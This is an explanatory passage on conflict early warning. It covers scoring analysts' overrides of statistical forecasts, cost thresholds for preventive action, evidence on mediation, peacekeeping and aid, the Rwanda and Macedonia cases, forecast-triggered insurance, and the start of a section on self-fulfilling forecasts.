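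No published record seems to show whether intelligence analysts improve conflict forecasts by overriding them. An agency could produce one with a form that takes a few minutes to fill in. The analyst writes down a probability before seeing the model's. The system then reveals the model's probability, and the analyst decides which probability to send to the minister and gives a reason for any change. When the forecast period ends, someone scores the analyst's original probability, the model's and the one the minister received.

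An entry for Kessara might list the analyst's first estimate of 10 percent, the model's forecast of 3 percent, and the 20 percent given to the minister. The reason recorded for the final figure would be an informant's report of 14 July that the governor was mobilising, which came after the model's news data ended on 30 June. A supervisor can use that end date to check whether the analyst adjusted the forecast for news the model had already included.

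Asking analysts to give a reason for overriding a forecast may improve the overrides as well as document them. In *Improving the Voluntary Integration of Statistical Forecasts and Judgment* (2000), Paul Goodwin reports a laboratory experiment on business forecasting. When people had to explicitly request a change to a statistical forecast and give a reason, they made fewer harmful changes to reliable forecasts and were no less willing to correct unreliable ones.

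The agency should group the reasons for overrides into a few categories so that it can score each category separately. An analyst may have new information, have found an error in the data, or think the model is forecasting the wrong event. Some overrides will have no reason beyond a feeling that the number is too low. If overrides based on new information improve forecasts and the others make them worse, the agency can allow only those based on new information.

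Analysts who are partly right can still score poorly. Suppose analysts override 40 forecasts over several years, raising each from 3 to 20 percent. The table shows the Brier score (lower is better) if conflict follows in four or five of those cases.

| Forecast | Four conflicts | Five conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Model, 3% | 0.095 | 0.118 |
| Analyst, 20% | 0.100 | 0.115 |
| Average of the two, 11.5% | 0.090 | 0.109 |

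With four conflicts, the true rate was 10 percent. The analysts had correctly identified cases where conflict was more than three times as likely as the model forecast, but they raised the probabilities so far that they scored worse than the model. An override of this size improves the score only if conflict follows in more than 11.5 percent of cases, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The average of the two forecasts scores better than either one in both columns, so an agency with a record like this should keep the overrides but make them smaller.

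A single extra conflict changes whether the analysts or the model did better, so 40 overrides are far too few to show which is more accurate. An agency could learn faster by also recording forecasts of more frequent events, such as whether anyone will die in fighting in a province next month. Skill at forecasting those events might not carry over to forecasting the end of a long peace, but the agency would at least find out which analysts make useful changes.

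The agency should score every forecast, including those that analysts left unchanged, because an analyst who correctly overrides three forecasts a year may have accepted ten others that were badly wrong. The agency could also choose at random which forecasts analysts may change before the minister sees them, and record the changes analysts would have made to the rest. This would show both whether the analysts' judgement is good and whether the power to override makes them more careful.

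## When acting on a forecast is worth the cost

A minister given a probability of war by a model or an analyst still has to decide whether to act. Acting wastes money if no war was coming, but waiting risks a loss that may be hundreds of times larger. A government can therefore be right to act even when war is unlikely.

### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability of war if the government does nothing, *e* the chance that its action prevents a war that would otherwise come, *L* the loss from a war and *C* the cost of acting. Doing nothing leads to an expected loss of *pL*. Acting costs *C* and leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting is cheaper when

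*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*

or, rearranged,

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

Suppose a war in Kessara would do $50 billion of damage, and foreign governments could spend $50 million on mediators, election observers and jobs in the northern province. If this package prevented 20 percent of the wars that would otherwise happen, it would be worth the money if the probability of war were above 0.5 percent. If it prevented only 5 percent of them, the threshold would be 2 percent.

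The probability and the loss have to refer to the same size of war. The model's 6 percent for Kessara is the chance of fighting that kills at least 25 people, and most such fighting does far less than $50 billion of damage. If one outbreak in six grew into a war that costly and the others did little damage, the right *p* would be 1 percent. The package would then be worth its cost if it worked 20 percent of the time, but not if it worked 5 percent.

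The table compares the package with three other measures against the same $50 billion war. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Chance of preventing the war | Threshold | False alarms per real one at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mediators for three months | $2 million | 2% | 0.2% | 499 |
| Mediators, observers and jobs | $50 million | 20% | 0.5% | 199 |
| Peacekeepers for a year | $1 billion | 40% | 5% | 19 |
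| Military intervention | $10 billion | 50% | 40% | 1.5 |

Most alarms about countries that have long been at peace are false. Cheap measures can make sense even when nearly every alarm is false, but expensive ones require much better forecasts.

Coercive measures need better forecasts for another reason, which is that they can start a war. Let *h* be the chance that acting provokes a war in a country that would have stayed at peace. The threshold becomes

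*p* > (*C* + *hL*) / ((*e* + *h*) × *L*)

If the $50 million package included sanctions that provoked a war in 1 percent of the countries that would otherwise have stayed at peace, the threshold for acting would rise from a 0.5 to a 5.2 percent chance of war. In 100 countries that each had a 1 percent chance of war, the package would prevent 0.2 wars on average and start about one.

Sometimes a government doesn't need a forecast. If the average peaceful country had a 2 percent chance of such a war each year, the package without sanctions would be worth its cost there, and a forecast would change that decision only if it put a country's risk below 0.5 percent. Forecasts are more useful when a government can't afford to act everywhere and has to choose where.

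### Mueller and Rauh's cost model

Mueller and Rauh applied similar reasoning to their monthly forecasts of conflict onset. In their model, a policymaker picks a cutoff and acts in every country whose forecast risk is above it.

They assumed that each onset costs $100 billion and that each month of action in one country costs $1 billion. They tried two values for the chance that action works, 25 percent and 5 percent. The table shows what each outcome costs under these assumptions.

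| Outcome | Action works 25% of the time | Action works 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, and violence was coming | $76 billion | $96 billion |
| Acts, and no violence was coming | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Doesn't act, and violence comes | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Doesn't act, and peace continues | 0 | 0 |

They then used their forecasts for 2005–2020 to find the cutoff for acting that gave the lowest total cost. It was 4.7 percent if action was effective and about 20 percent if it was ineffective, close to the 4 and 20 percent that the threshold rule gives. At these cutoffs, the policymaker would have acted in about 25 countries a month in the first case and 10 in the second. Compared with never acting, this would have saved $13 trillion in the first case and $1 trillion in the second.

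These savings already account for the cost of the interventions. Acting in 25 countries a month at $1 billion each would cost $300 billion a year, more than twice the roughly $130 billion of official aid that went to fragile and conflict-affected countries in 2022.

The assumed loss is also too high for many of the events in the model. Mueller and Rauh call their assumptions relatively conservative, and note that the World Bank estimated Syria's lost output from 2011 to 2016 alone at $226 billion. But they define an onset so broadly that a single death after a quiet month in a long war counts as a new one, with its own $100 billion loss. At $100 billion each, the 2,112 onsets in their data would have cost $211 trillion, a total that counts the losses from many wars several times.

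The $13 trillion is therefore better read as an illustration than as an estimate of what governments could save. The model does show that when action works less often, the best policy is to act in fewer countries, and only in those at highest risk. At either success rate, most of the action goes to countries that have recently had violence, because few long-peaceful countries reach even the 4.7 percent cutoff in a single month.

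### The IMF working paper

In *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) also count the later wars that tend to follow a first one. They sorted countries into 12 risk stages for each month from 2000 to April 2023 and measured how often countries moved between stages. A country at very low risk has a 97 percent chance of still being there three months later. Because of the conflict trap, a country with serious fighting rarely returns directly to very low risk, so preventing the first war also prevents some of the later ones.

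In this model, a government can pay for a policy that makes moves towards war less likely and moves towards peace more likely. The central scenario assumes that policies work 5 percent of the time. In that scenario, each dollar spent brings benefits worth $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence. The return is as high as $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence, and $27 where serious fighting is under way. It is lower during a war partly because intervening costs far more then.

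These returns are higher than the $16 per dollar that the World Bank estimated in 2018, and much of the difference comes from counting repeated wars. They also depend heavily on war's effect on economic growth. Without that effect, and under the paper's most pessimistic assumptions, prevention pays for itself in only four of the 12 stages, and only one of those four describes countries without recent violence.

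Both calculations combine measurements with assumptions.

| Input | Mueller and Rauh | Mueller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How risk develops | Measured, from forecasts and outcomes in 2005–2020 | Measured, from moves between stages in 2000–2023 |
| Loss from conflict | Assumed, $100 billion per onset | Partly measured, with output falling 9.2% a year in the most violent stage. Assumed values of $900,000 per life and $100 per refugee |
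| Cost of acting | Assumed, $1 billion per country a month | Assumed, $3 per inhabitant a year, plus $10,000 to $200,000 per expected death |
| Chance that action works | Assumed, 25% or 5% | Assumed, 2%, 5% or 10% |

The savings and returns are estimates from these models, not observed outcomes. They depend most on the cost and effectiveness of prevention, which are both assumed. The IMF paper sets its costs with advice from policymakers, and states that its aim is to illustrate the benefits of prevention, not to find the true value of any particular measure.

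The model also assumes that governments use forecasts consistently. *If You Only Have a Hammer* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), which describes the theory behind the model, finds that the benefits of prevention depend critically on this consistency. It also finds that a government able to calm a conflict late has less reason to prevent it early. Under the threshold rule, if late action could halve the damage from a war in Kessara to $25 billion, the threshold for buying the $50 million package now would double to 1 percent.

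### How well preventive measures work

Measuring *e* is hard because mediators often go where war is already likely, which makes mediation look harmful, or choose disputes that are ready to be settled, which makes it look better than it is. Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, reviews the research on outside intervention and concludes that nobody has clearly established that mediation causes peace. Mediation in civil wars often coincides with peace agreements, but few studies account for how mediators select conflicts. Beardsley tried to do so for international crises and found that mediation helped the parties reach agreement but could make peace less durable in the long run.

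The evidence for peacekeeping is stronger. Rohner cites Ruggeri and colleagues, who found that sending peacekeepers to an area in Africa made fighting there 14 percent less likely to last another year. Fjelde and colleagues found that having 3,000 peacekeepers rather than none in an area of about 55 by 55 kilometres halved the risk of an attack on civilians, although this protected people from rebels and not from governments. But these studies mostly concern places already at war or just emerging from it. They don't show what effect peacekeepers would have in Kessara, where the president might refuse to let them in.

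The effect of aid on conflict depends on its form and on who can seize it. In a randomised trial in Niger, Premand and Rohner found that cash payments briefly increased attacks by outside groups, especially Boko Haram. Nunn and Qian found that American food aid, if anything, increased the risk of conflict. Programmes that provide work or schooling have a better record. Fetzer found that guaranteed employment in rural India reduced violence, and Rohner and Saia found that building schools in Indonesia made conflict less likely. One explanation is that jobs and education give people more to lose by fighting and are harder for armed groups to steal than cash or food.

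Suddenly stopping aid can be dangerous even if starting it doesn't reliably bring peace. *Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) compared 870 African regions before and after the American aid agency USAID was closed in January 2025. In the regions that had relied most on USAID, conflict events rose by about 12.3 percent and battles by 7.3 percent, according to Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID cuts fueled rising conflict across Africa, new study finds* (2026). Trends in these regions had been similar to those elsewhere in the 11 months before the cuts, which makes it more likely that the cuts caused the rise. The researchers warn that withdrawing aid isn't the reverse of increasing it, so a new programme of the same size might not reduce conflict by as much.

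Economic policy can also affect violence. The IMF paper compared countries whose budget balances improved unexpectedly with others that had faced a similar forecast of violence. An improvement of at least 1.5 percent of national output led to about 9 percent fewer conflict deaths, but unexpected spending cuts of at least 1.1 percent of output led to 8.5 percent more. A government that wants a sounder budget and less violence should therefore be careful about cutting spending.

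The paper also finds that IMF lending programmes reduce the chance of any conflict death in a given month by about 1.5 percentage points, rising to around four points after a year. Other donors often arrive at the same time, so some of the reduction may be due to them. One of the paper's authors works at the IMF, which has an interest in this result.

The 9 percent fall in deaths is about what the model produces when it assumes that policies work 10 percent of the time, so an assumption of 5 percent doesn't look too high. But the measures that achieve this may cost much more than the model assumes. Paying for the budget improvement with grants would cost about $10 per inhabitant in Chad and $100 in Libya, against $3 in the model. The authors reply that the returns are high enough to justify spending more than $200 per person, and that grants have other benefits. The fall in deaths also occurred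 in existing conflicts, whereas *e* for a country like Kessara measures the prevention of a new one.

Coercive measures have the weakest record. Rohner cites findings by Hultman and Peksen that economic sanctions may make fighting worse and that arms embargoes are likely to reduce it, though embargoes are hard to enforce. Dube and Naidu found that American military aid to Colombia increased attacks by paramilitaries. So *h*, the chance of making matters worse, may be well above zero for these measures.

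A ministry that can't estimate *e* can use the rule to calculate how effective a measure must be to justify its cost. If Kessara has a 1 percent chance of a $50 billion war, the expected loss is $500 million. The $50 million package must prevent at least 10 percent of such wars to pay for itself, which the evidence neither confirms nor rules out. Sending two mediators for $2 million would need to prevent only 0.4 percent. Uncertainty about how well mediation works is therefore a poor reason not to send them, unless they might do harm.

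### Judgements the rule depends on

The size of *L* depends on whose losses a government counts. Most of the $50 billion would fall on the people of Kessara. A foreign finance ministry might count only its own country's share, perhaps $1 billion in relief, lost trade and the cost of receiving refugees. Its threshold for the $50 million package would then be 25 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Two governments can therefore agree on the forecast and on how well the package works, but disagree about whether to pay for it.

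Estimating the loss from a war also requires putting a price on lives. If a war killed 20,000 people, valuing each life at $900,000 would add $18 billion to the loss, and valuing each at $2 million would add $40 billion. The IMF paper's figure of $100 per refugee is the UN refugee agency's budget divided by the number of refugees, so it measures what the agency spends, which is far less than what refugees lose. Measuring economic damage in dollars also makes a war in a rich country look worse than an equally deadly one in a poor country, and forecasting can't settle whether that is acceptable.

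Ministers must also choose which measure to take, and the one with the lowest threshold isn't necessarily the best. At a 1 percent chance of war, the two mediators in the earlier table would bring an expected net benefit of $8 million, while the larger package would bring $50 million. But estimating those benefits requires knowing what the dispute is about. If the governor wants a cabinet seat, jobs in the north may make no difference, and a mediator who can arrange the seat may be worth far more than the table suggests. The IMF model doesn't specify what the policy is, so it can't help with this choice.

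Some measures are worth paying for even if no war is coming. If the jobs in the northern province produced $40 million of useful work, the package's net cost would be $10 million, and its threshold would fall to 0.1 percent. But policies that help the economy don't always reduce the risk of conflict. Research by Sonno, cited in the IMF paper, found that investment by multinational companies in Africa increased violence, especially where it required a lot of land.

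The IMF paper counted 34 countries at high risk in 2024. A minister who can give serious attention to only five needs to know where acting would do the most good, and that may not be in the five countries where war is most likely. A country with a 40 percent chance of a war that no outsider can influence should rank below one with a 5 percent chance of a war that a few phone calls might prevent.

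### The cost of false alarms

In Mueller and Rauh's model, a false alarm costs only the money spent on acting. In a ministry, it can also make officials less willing to listen to the next warning. Let *F* be the cost of this lost credibility. It arises only when no war was coming, so the threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* + *F*) / (*e* × *L* + *F*)

Suppose each false alarm makes the minister one percentage point less likely to act on the next real warning. Acting on a real warning about Kessara has a 20 percent chance of preventing a $50 billion war, so it is worth $10 billion before costs. Each false alarm therefore causes an expected loss of $100 million, twice the price of the package. Counting this loss raises the threshold for buying the package from a 0.5 percent chance of war to about 1.5 percent, so the package is no longer worth buying at a 1 percent chance.

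The one-point figure is invented, and the real loss of credibility would depend on how an agency presents its warnings. An official who tells the minister that war is coming loses more credibility when it doesn't come than one who says that about one in 100 such cases leads to war and that acting costs little. An agency can also reserve its most urgent warnings for cases that call for expensive measures, and let desk officers approve inexpensive ones without involving the minister. If 99 of every 100 small mediation missions prove unnecessary, nobody loses much credibility, provided the people paying for them expected it.

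## What turns a warning into preventive action

A cheap preventive measure can be worth its cost even when war is unlikely, but governments often do nothing after a clear warning. People who work in conflict prevention call the failure to act on a warning in time the warning-response gap, and many of them think it does more harm than inaccurate forecasts do.

*Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, argues that even robust early warning systems rarely lead to timely political action. Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems* reports that donors, aid workers and refugee-led groups who met in Nairobi in May 2026 took a similar view of displacement caused by conflict, and saw the obstacle to timely action as institutional, not technical.

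This claim is more convincing for countries with war or repeated violence, where most of the people who make it work and where forecasts are fairly accurate. For countries that have long been at peace, most alarms are false, so a minister has reason to doubt them. People also overestimate the gap between warning and action because they remember the ignored warnings that came true, while nobody seems to keep a list of those after which nothing happened.

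### Why officials don't act

Wars already in progress take up most of policymakers' attention. Monnier and colleagues count more than 60 armed conflicts in 2024, up by a third from ten years earlier. A minister evacuating an embassy in one country has little time to consider a 1 percent chance of war in another.

Officials also can't easily claim credit for a war that didn't happen. Suppose governments bought the $50 million package of mediators, observers and jobs for 1,000 countries like Kessara, each with a 1 percent chance of a major war, and the package prevented 20 percent of the wars that would otherwise have happened. Eight countries would still go to war and 992 would stay at peace, but only two of those 992 would be at peace because of the package. Nobody could tell which two, and critics who called the money wasted would be right about the other 990.

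Responsibility for acting on a warning is often split between agencies. A foreign ministry may have mediators, a development agency the money to create jobs, and a defence ministry the satellite images, so each can reasonably expect another to act first. Monnier and colleagues blame ambiguous mandates and unclear criteria for when to respond, and add that many places lack the means to respond quickly.

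Many warnings don't include a recommended action. A desk officer who sees Kessara's northern province turn from yellow to orange on a map can't tell from it what to propose at a meeting, because the colour doesn't show what is causing the danger.

Finally, the government concerned may object. Kessara's president may think that talk of civil war insults him and frightens investors, and he can refuse visas to the mediators. He may also be planning the violence himself, in which case warning him can do harm.

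### Rwanda, January 1994

The best-known ignored warning reached UN headquarters in New York on 10 January 1994, according to History News Network's *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* (2014). It came from Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding UN peacekeepers in Rwanda. His source, Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, was a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, a militia tied to the president's party.

Few warnings of mass violence have been so specific. Frontline's *The Warning That Was Ignored* reports that the informant described plans to exterminate Tutsis, gave the location of weapons caches, and said the militia meant to provoke and kill Belgian troops so that Belgium would withdraw its soldiers. Dallaire requested protection for the informant and announced that he would raid the caches.

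Headquarters told Dallaire the same day to take no immediate action. According to a list of the cables compiled by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Kofi Annan's peacekeeping department ordered the mission on 11 January to take the allegations to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. On 12 January, Dallaire reported that the president seemed "very scared" by the news of the caches. The mission's political head then reported on meetings with the president and Western ambassadors.

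The warning reached New York, the president and several governments within three days. The UN could have let Dallaire raid the caches, moved the informant to safety, investigated further or asked for more troops. Instead, it confronted the president, whose party's militia was the subject of the warning. According to the encyclopedia entry *January 11, 1994, Cable of General Dallaire to UN Headquarters*, officials in New York never ordered further investigation. Annan and his deputy, Iqbal Riza, later said they had received so much information that they didn't realise the cable's significance.

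Headquarters had reasons for caution. Three months earlier, 18 American soldiers had died in a raid in Somalia, and UN officials feared a repeat. The museum's *The "Genocide Fax"* explains that Dallaire's mission also lacked the intelligence staff to assess Turatsinze's reliability, and that Dallaire later testified that he had acted largely on instinct, using information nobody had corroborated.

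The killing began on 7 April. Militiamen took a leading part in murdering at least half a million Tutsis in 100 days. Soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers on the first day, and Belgium withdrew its remaining peacekeepers. On 21 April, when the genocide was already under way and no longer had to be forecast, the Security Council voted to cut the UN force from about 2,500 troops to 270.

That vote, more than the cable, suggests that accuracy wasn't the main obstacle. The United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999) records that Ingvar Carlsson, the former Swedish prime minister who led the UN's inquiry, called a lack of resources and commitment the "overriding failure". But the inquiry's report (United Nations, 1999) has a separate conclusion on the lack of analytical capacity. A unit that could have checked Turatsinze's story might have made the cable harder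 to set aside. Nobody knows whether a raid would have prevented the genocide, since the militia could have bought more weapons and did much of its killing with machetes.

### Macedonia, 1992 to 1999

In late 1992, many diplomats feared that the war in Bosnia would spread to Macedonia, which had left Yugoslavia the year before. Macedonia had a disputed border with Serbia, a large Albanian minority and hardly any army. In November its president, Kiro Gligorov, asked the UN for observers.

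The warning was much vaguer than Dallaire's and included no date, unit or plan of attack. But Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali sent a team to look, and on 11 December the Security Council authorised troops to watch Macedonia's borders with Serbia and Albania and report anything that could threaten the country. The first soldiers arrived in January 1993, followed by a Nordic battalion and, in July, about 300 Americans. It was the first time the UN had sent peacekeepers before any fighting started.

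Action was easier because the government wanted the troops, the force needed only about 1,000 people, and observing a border was much less dangerous than raiding a militia's weapons store. European governments also had a strong interest in stopping the Yugoslav wars from spreading to Greece, Bulgaria or Albania.

Macedonia stayed out of the wars while the UN troops were there. In 1994, when Serbian soldiers occupied a hill on the disputed border, the UN commander negotiated their withdrawal. China vetoed the mission's renewal in February 1999, after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. Two years later, fighting broke out between Albanian insurgents and the Macedonian army.

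Six years of peace are weak evidence of how well the mission worked, because peace may have been likely anyway. The Yugoslav army had left Macedonia without a fight in spring 1992, Serbia was busy elsewhere, and there is no good evidence that it had decided to attack. Macedonia's governments also included Albanian parties. Suppose the chance of war in those years was 20 percent without the troops. A perfectly effective mission would then have raised the chance of peace from 80 to 100 percent, making it only 1.25 times as likely.

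The fighting in 2001 is also hard to interpret. It might suggest that the troops had been keeping the peace, but the Kosovo war had meanwhile filled the region with weapons and experienced fighters. The UN had also sent its troops mainly to watch for an attack from abroad, not a rebellion. Macedonia is therefore weak evidence that acting on a warning prevented a war, although it is good evidence that governments can act before one starts.

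A panel described in Uppsala University's *Agenda, Monday 15 June (Stockholm)* complained that success stories in preventing atrocities are often anecdotal, and that people repeatedly cite the same few. It proposed using risk forecasts to find countries where the danger was high but no atrocity followed. That would at least stop researchers from choosing cases because they are famous, though some of the forecasts would be false alarms.

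### What a warning needs

These two cases suggest several conditions for action, and other evidence helps to show how much each one matters.

A warning has to leave enough time to carry out the preventive measure. Dallaire planned his raid for within 36 hours and had three months before the killing began, so he had enough time. Macedonia's observers took about two months from request to first arrival. Giving people cash takes less time. *FSFC*, an article by Torero Cullen, chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes how a flood forecast in Bangladesh in 2020 let agencies send $53 each to 23,000 families a week early. In 2019, help had come more than 100 days after the worst of the flooding. A jobs programme in Kessara's north might need two years, so a forecast for the next three months would come too late for it.

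Sometimes officials lack timely information even about the present. Because official counts arrive weeks late, the UN refugee agency's eRADAR system estimates every night how many people are crossing at more than 100 border points in the Middle East and North Africa. Uppsala University's *Agenda, Tuesday 16 June (Stockholm)* describes it as "nowcasting, not forecasting".

More detail about places and people does not always lead to more preventive action. The Rwandan warning was far more detailed than the Macedonian one but led to less action. How much detail officials need depends on the measure. They need an address to order a raid, but they can send a border patrol if they know which border to watch. A mediator needs to know who is in dispute and about what.

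A warning also has to reach someone with the authority to act. Dallaire sent his cable to the Secretary-General's military adviser. The peacekeeping department could forbid a raid, but only the Security Council could enlarge the force or widen its mandate. The department didn't show the Council the cable, and doing so would have been risky because Rwanda's government had just taken a seat there. Gligorov's request went to the Secretary-General and then to the Council, which had the authority to approve it.

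The Macedonia mission went ahead without money set aside in advance, but it depended on a willing Council and on countries offering troops, and both are rarely available. Humanitarian agencies have started to arrange funding through anticipatory action, in which they agree on a threshold, a budget and a plan before a disaster. Torero Cullen counts 107 such schemes in 2023, which released $198 million for 12.8 million people, or about $15 each. By 2025 there were 262, according to Anticipation Hub, but only a small fraction dealt with conflict.

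Local partners can supply both the warning and the response. In a study of eight conflict-affected countries, the Danish Refugee Council found that households moved relatives and belongings long before aid agencies reacted, using local signs that the agencies often missed. But without help, even families who recognised the signs sold what they owned, borrowed money or ate less. Local partners also aren't necessarily neutral. The UN's official partner in Kigali was President Habyarimana, and an aid agency in Kessara that relied on the governor's staff would have a similar problem.

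Trust in the source matters partly because it can replace evidence that nobody has time to collect. Turatsinze had no track record with the UN, and nobody in New York tried to check his story. In Macedonia, the UN sent its own people to look before it decided. A model's developers can build trust by publishing its past forecasts and scores. Participants at a 2026 UN panel also argued that agencies can learn from false information. UNSSC reports that a planted story can reveal what the people who planted it intend.

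### Insurance that pays out on a forecast

A trigger is a threshold, agreed in advance, for releasing money or starting action. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, used one for typhoons in the Philippines. The trigger released money if a forecast gave more than a 50 percent chance that a storm would damage 80,000 houses in a given area.

Doing the same for war looked unrealistic as recently as 2022, when the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data reviewed conflict models and saw no immediate use for them as triggers. The models were weak at predicting new conflicts, and their forecasts had no clear link to how many people would need help.

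The FAO and the VIEWS team are trying to solve these problems by developing a conflict index for the Financing for Shock-Driven Food Crisis Facility (FSFC), a planned fund that would release money before food crises. According to VIEWS, the index would identify spikes in conflict and could trigger parametric insurance. This type of insurance pays a fixed sum when a measurement passes a threshold, whereas ordinary insurance pays only after somebody has assessed the damage. A member of the team presented preliminary research on such triggers in Rome on 20 April 2026, according to the VIEWS website.

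A contract for Kessara might work like this. The modellers calculate what the model would have forecast in each month since 1990, using only the data available at the time. The insurer and the FAO then choose a threshold that the forecasts would have passed about once in ten years, such as 200 deaths in the north over the next six months. They agree on a $5 million payout and how to spend it, perhaps on food stores and cash for families likely to flee. Each month, an independent party compares the new forecast with the threshold. If the forecast passes it, the insurer pays, whether or not fighting follows.

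An event expected once in ten years has a 10 percent chance of happening in any one year, so this contract would pay out $500,000 a year on average, and the insurer would charge more than that. The FSFC plans to use cash for common events and reserve insurance for rare ones. Torero Cullen describes four layers:

| Layer | What it covers | How it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frequent, mild events, such as those expected every five years | Adds money to existing anticipatory schemes |
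| 2 | Events that nobody planned for or that can't be insured | Cash |
| 3 | Moderate events, expected once in 7 to 25 years | Cash, released by a trigger |
| 4 | Extreme events, expected less than once in 25 years | Reinsurance, which is insurance bought on the market that insurers use |

The rare events are expensive to insure. In Torero Cullen's example, the premium is 7.11 percent a year, so $53 million buys $745 million of cover for events expected once in 25 to 100 years. Since each event has at most a 4 percent chance of happening in a given year, payouts should average no more than about $30 million a year. The FSFC would pay the difference between the premium and the average payout in order to get large sums at short notice.

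Storms are much easier to insure than wars. For Haiti, the FSFC's trigger is a storm of category 3 or higher that affects more than 500,000 people, and at least six storms between 1963 and 2016 would have met it. VIEWS' data go back only to 1990, so a conflict expected once in 25 years would appear in them once or twice per country, if at all. The model also changes, and PRIO reports that the VIEWS team has completely rewritten its forecasting software. After such a change, a threshold of 200 deaths might be easier or harder to reach, so a contract would have to stay with one version of the model or recalculate the threshold.

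The bigger problem is basis risk, which the Climate Policy Initiative (2026) defines as payouts that don't perfectly match losses. In the earlier example of 100 long-peaceful countries, a model raised 15 flags in five years and three were right. If each flag released $10 million, the scheme would pay out $150 million, with $120 million going to countries that stayed at peace. Twelve of the 15 countries where conflict started would get nothing. Where people are already fighting, most flags from the same type of model are right, so it is much more realistic to trigger payouts on forecasts of worsening wars than on forecasts of new ones.

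Even a correct forecast of fighting may be a poor guide to hunger. Fighting that kills 200 people near a port handling the country's grain could cause far more hunger than fighting that kills 200 in empty mountains. PRIO is also building forecasts of how many people will need help, which would be a better basis for payouts, but it hadn't finished them by February 2026.

Insurance may not be the best way to pay for early action. A study of forecast-based drought insurance in Malawi and Zambia, summarised by the Geneva Association, found that the insurance was valuable mainly because it helped countries build the procedures they needed to act early. The insurance itself added little when basis risk was high or when early action was cost-effective, presumably because a government can then do better by paying for the action directly.

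Money from the FSFC would also do little to stop a war, because it would provide food and cash to people in danger but would not bring the governor and the president to a settlement.

### What automatic release gains and loses

Automatic release of funds removes several causes of inaction. The money is already set aside, so officials don't have to take it from a current emergency. They also don't have to persuade a minister or need credit for the decision. Agencies know in advance how much they will get and can hire trucks or register families before the danger is close.

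The design speeds up human decisions as much as it replaces them, although Torero Cullen presents its removal of discretion as an advantage. People would still choose the threshold, the size of the payout and the plan for spending it, and committees would authorise payments within hours of a trigger. The FAO's *The Financing for Shock-Driven Food Crisis Facility* gives control of the cash to a committee of independent experts.

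A fully automatic payment would leave out what an analyst knows and the model doesn't. The money would still go out if Kessara's governor accepted a cabinet seat the day before a payout, and none would go out if he secretly armed 2,000 men. Automatic payments can also do harm. In the Niger trial described earlier, cash briefly increased attacks. Someone also has to be able to stop a payment to a town that an armed group has just taken. Governments might also try to influence the figures that a payout depends on.

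The Danish Refugee Council is expanding a system that keeps some local judgement. A model first identifies districts where it expects unusually large increases in displacement. People in those districts then watch for signs such as closed roads, disrupted markets or more armed men. Suppose that one in five of the model's alarms is correct, and that residents see such signs in 80 percent of the districts in real danger and 20 percent of the others. If money were sent only when residents' reports supported the model's alarm, half of the payments would go to districts in real danger, compared with a fifth if the model were used alone. But the system would miss a fifth of the real dangers the model found.

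Agencies could also release money automatically after 48 hours unless a named official objected in writing. The payment would then go ahead if officials did nothing, but the named official could still stop it after learning something decisive.

### The 2026 Data for Peace conference

People who build and use early warning systems met in Stockholm and online for the Data for Peace conference from 15 to 17 June 2026. About 150 attended in person and more than 1,500 registered for the online day. The Center on International Cooperation's conference report, *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, first covers data, AI and models. It then discusses what it calls the harder questions: how much trust, accountability and political will a warning needs before anyone can act on it, and whom early warning systems serve.

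The Danish Refugee Council and the UN human rights office disagreed about whether information was still the main problem. The Council introduced its panel by saying that the challenge was now the political, financial and operational commitment to act under uncertainty. The human rights office introduced its own by arguing that most systems detect crises only after escalation has begun, because they measure violence instead of discrimination, shrinking freedoms and other causes. Both can be right, since the Council works mostly with people fleeing existing conflicts and the human rights office wants to act before a conflict starts.

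Speakers with field experience stressed the systems needed to interpret and act on a warning. One from the Somali Resilience Program, in a post that the Data for Peace Conference shared, said that Somalia often has warnings but needs local people to trust and interpret them, and clear rules and money in place before a crisis. These are the views of people who run such programmes, not measurements, but they fit what happened in Rwanda better than the explanation that forecasts were poor.

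The UN Development Programme and its partners launched INFORM Warning at the conference. The system estimates how the risk of crises may change over the next 12 months. At the launch, participants used its forecasts to practise deciding where to send money early. This exercise addresses the complaint that warnings come without guidance on how to respond, though participants didn't have to commit real money.

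### Cuts to aid and early warning

Governments have cut funding for acting on warnings while the number of wars has risen. Monnier and colleagues put the humanitarian funding shortfall in 2025 at $32 billion, and report that aid and peace missions were closing. The cuts included the closure of USAID. FEWS NET, an American famine warning system, also went offline in January 2025 when the US government froze foreign aid, and took months to return. The organisers of a panel in Stockholm listed "substantial budget cuts for conflict prevention" among the pressures that might force forecasters to rethink their models.

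New types of finance can't replace this money. The World Food Programme has insurance that pays for a fast response to drought in Syria, but CSIS's *Disaster Risk Financing in Fragile Contexts* points out that the insurance can't fill the gap left by donors. The FSFC also depends on donors. In September 2025 the FAO was still seeking $100 million to start it, half for a cash reserve and half for reinsurance (FAO, 2025).

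Forecasting is a tiny part of the total. The $700,000 grant that PRIO received to extend VIEWS over 30 months is about 0.002 percent of the 2025 shortfall. Cutting such grants saves almost nothing, but the grants can't make up for a lack of money to act. PRIO's project has also been short of money. Building reliable software cost more than the team expected, and the team warns that the final models may be less ambitious than planned.

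## How a forecast can change the events it predicts

When a government acts on a warning and no war follows, the forecast can look wrong even if it was right. A forecast is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent what it predicted. It is self-fulfilling if it helps cause the event, for example because people who expect an attack flee, arm themselves or strike first. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because a forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains. Computer scientists call forecasts that affect their own outcomes "performative". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) applies the term to both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts.

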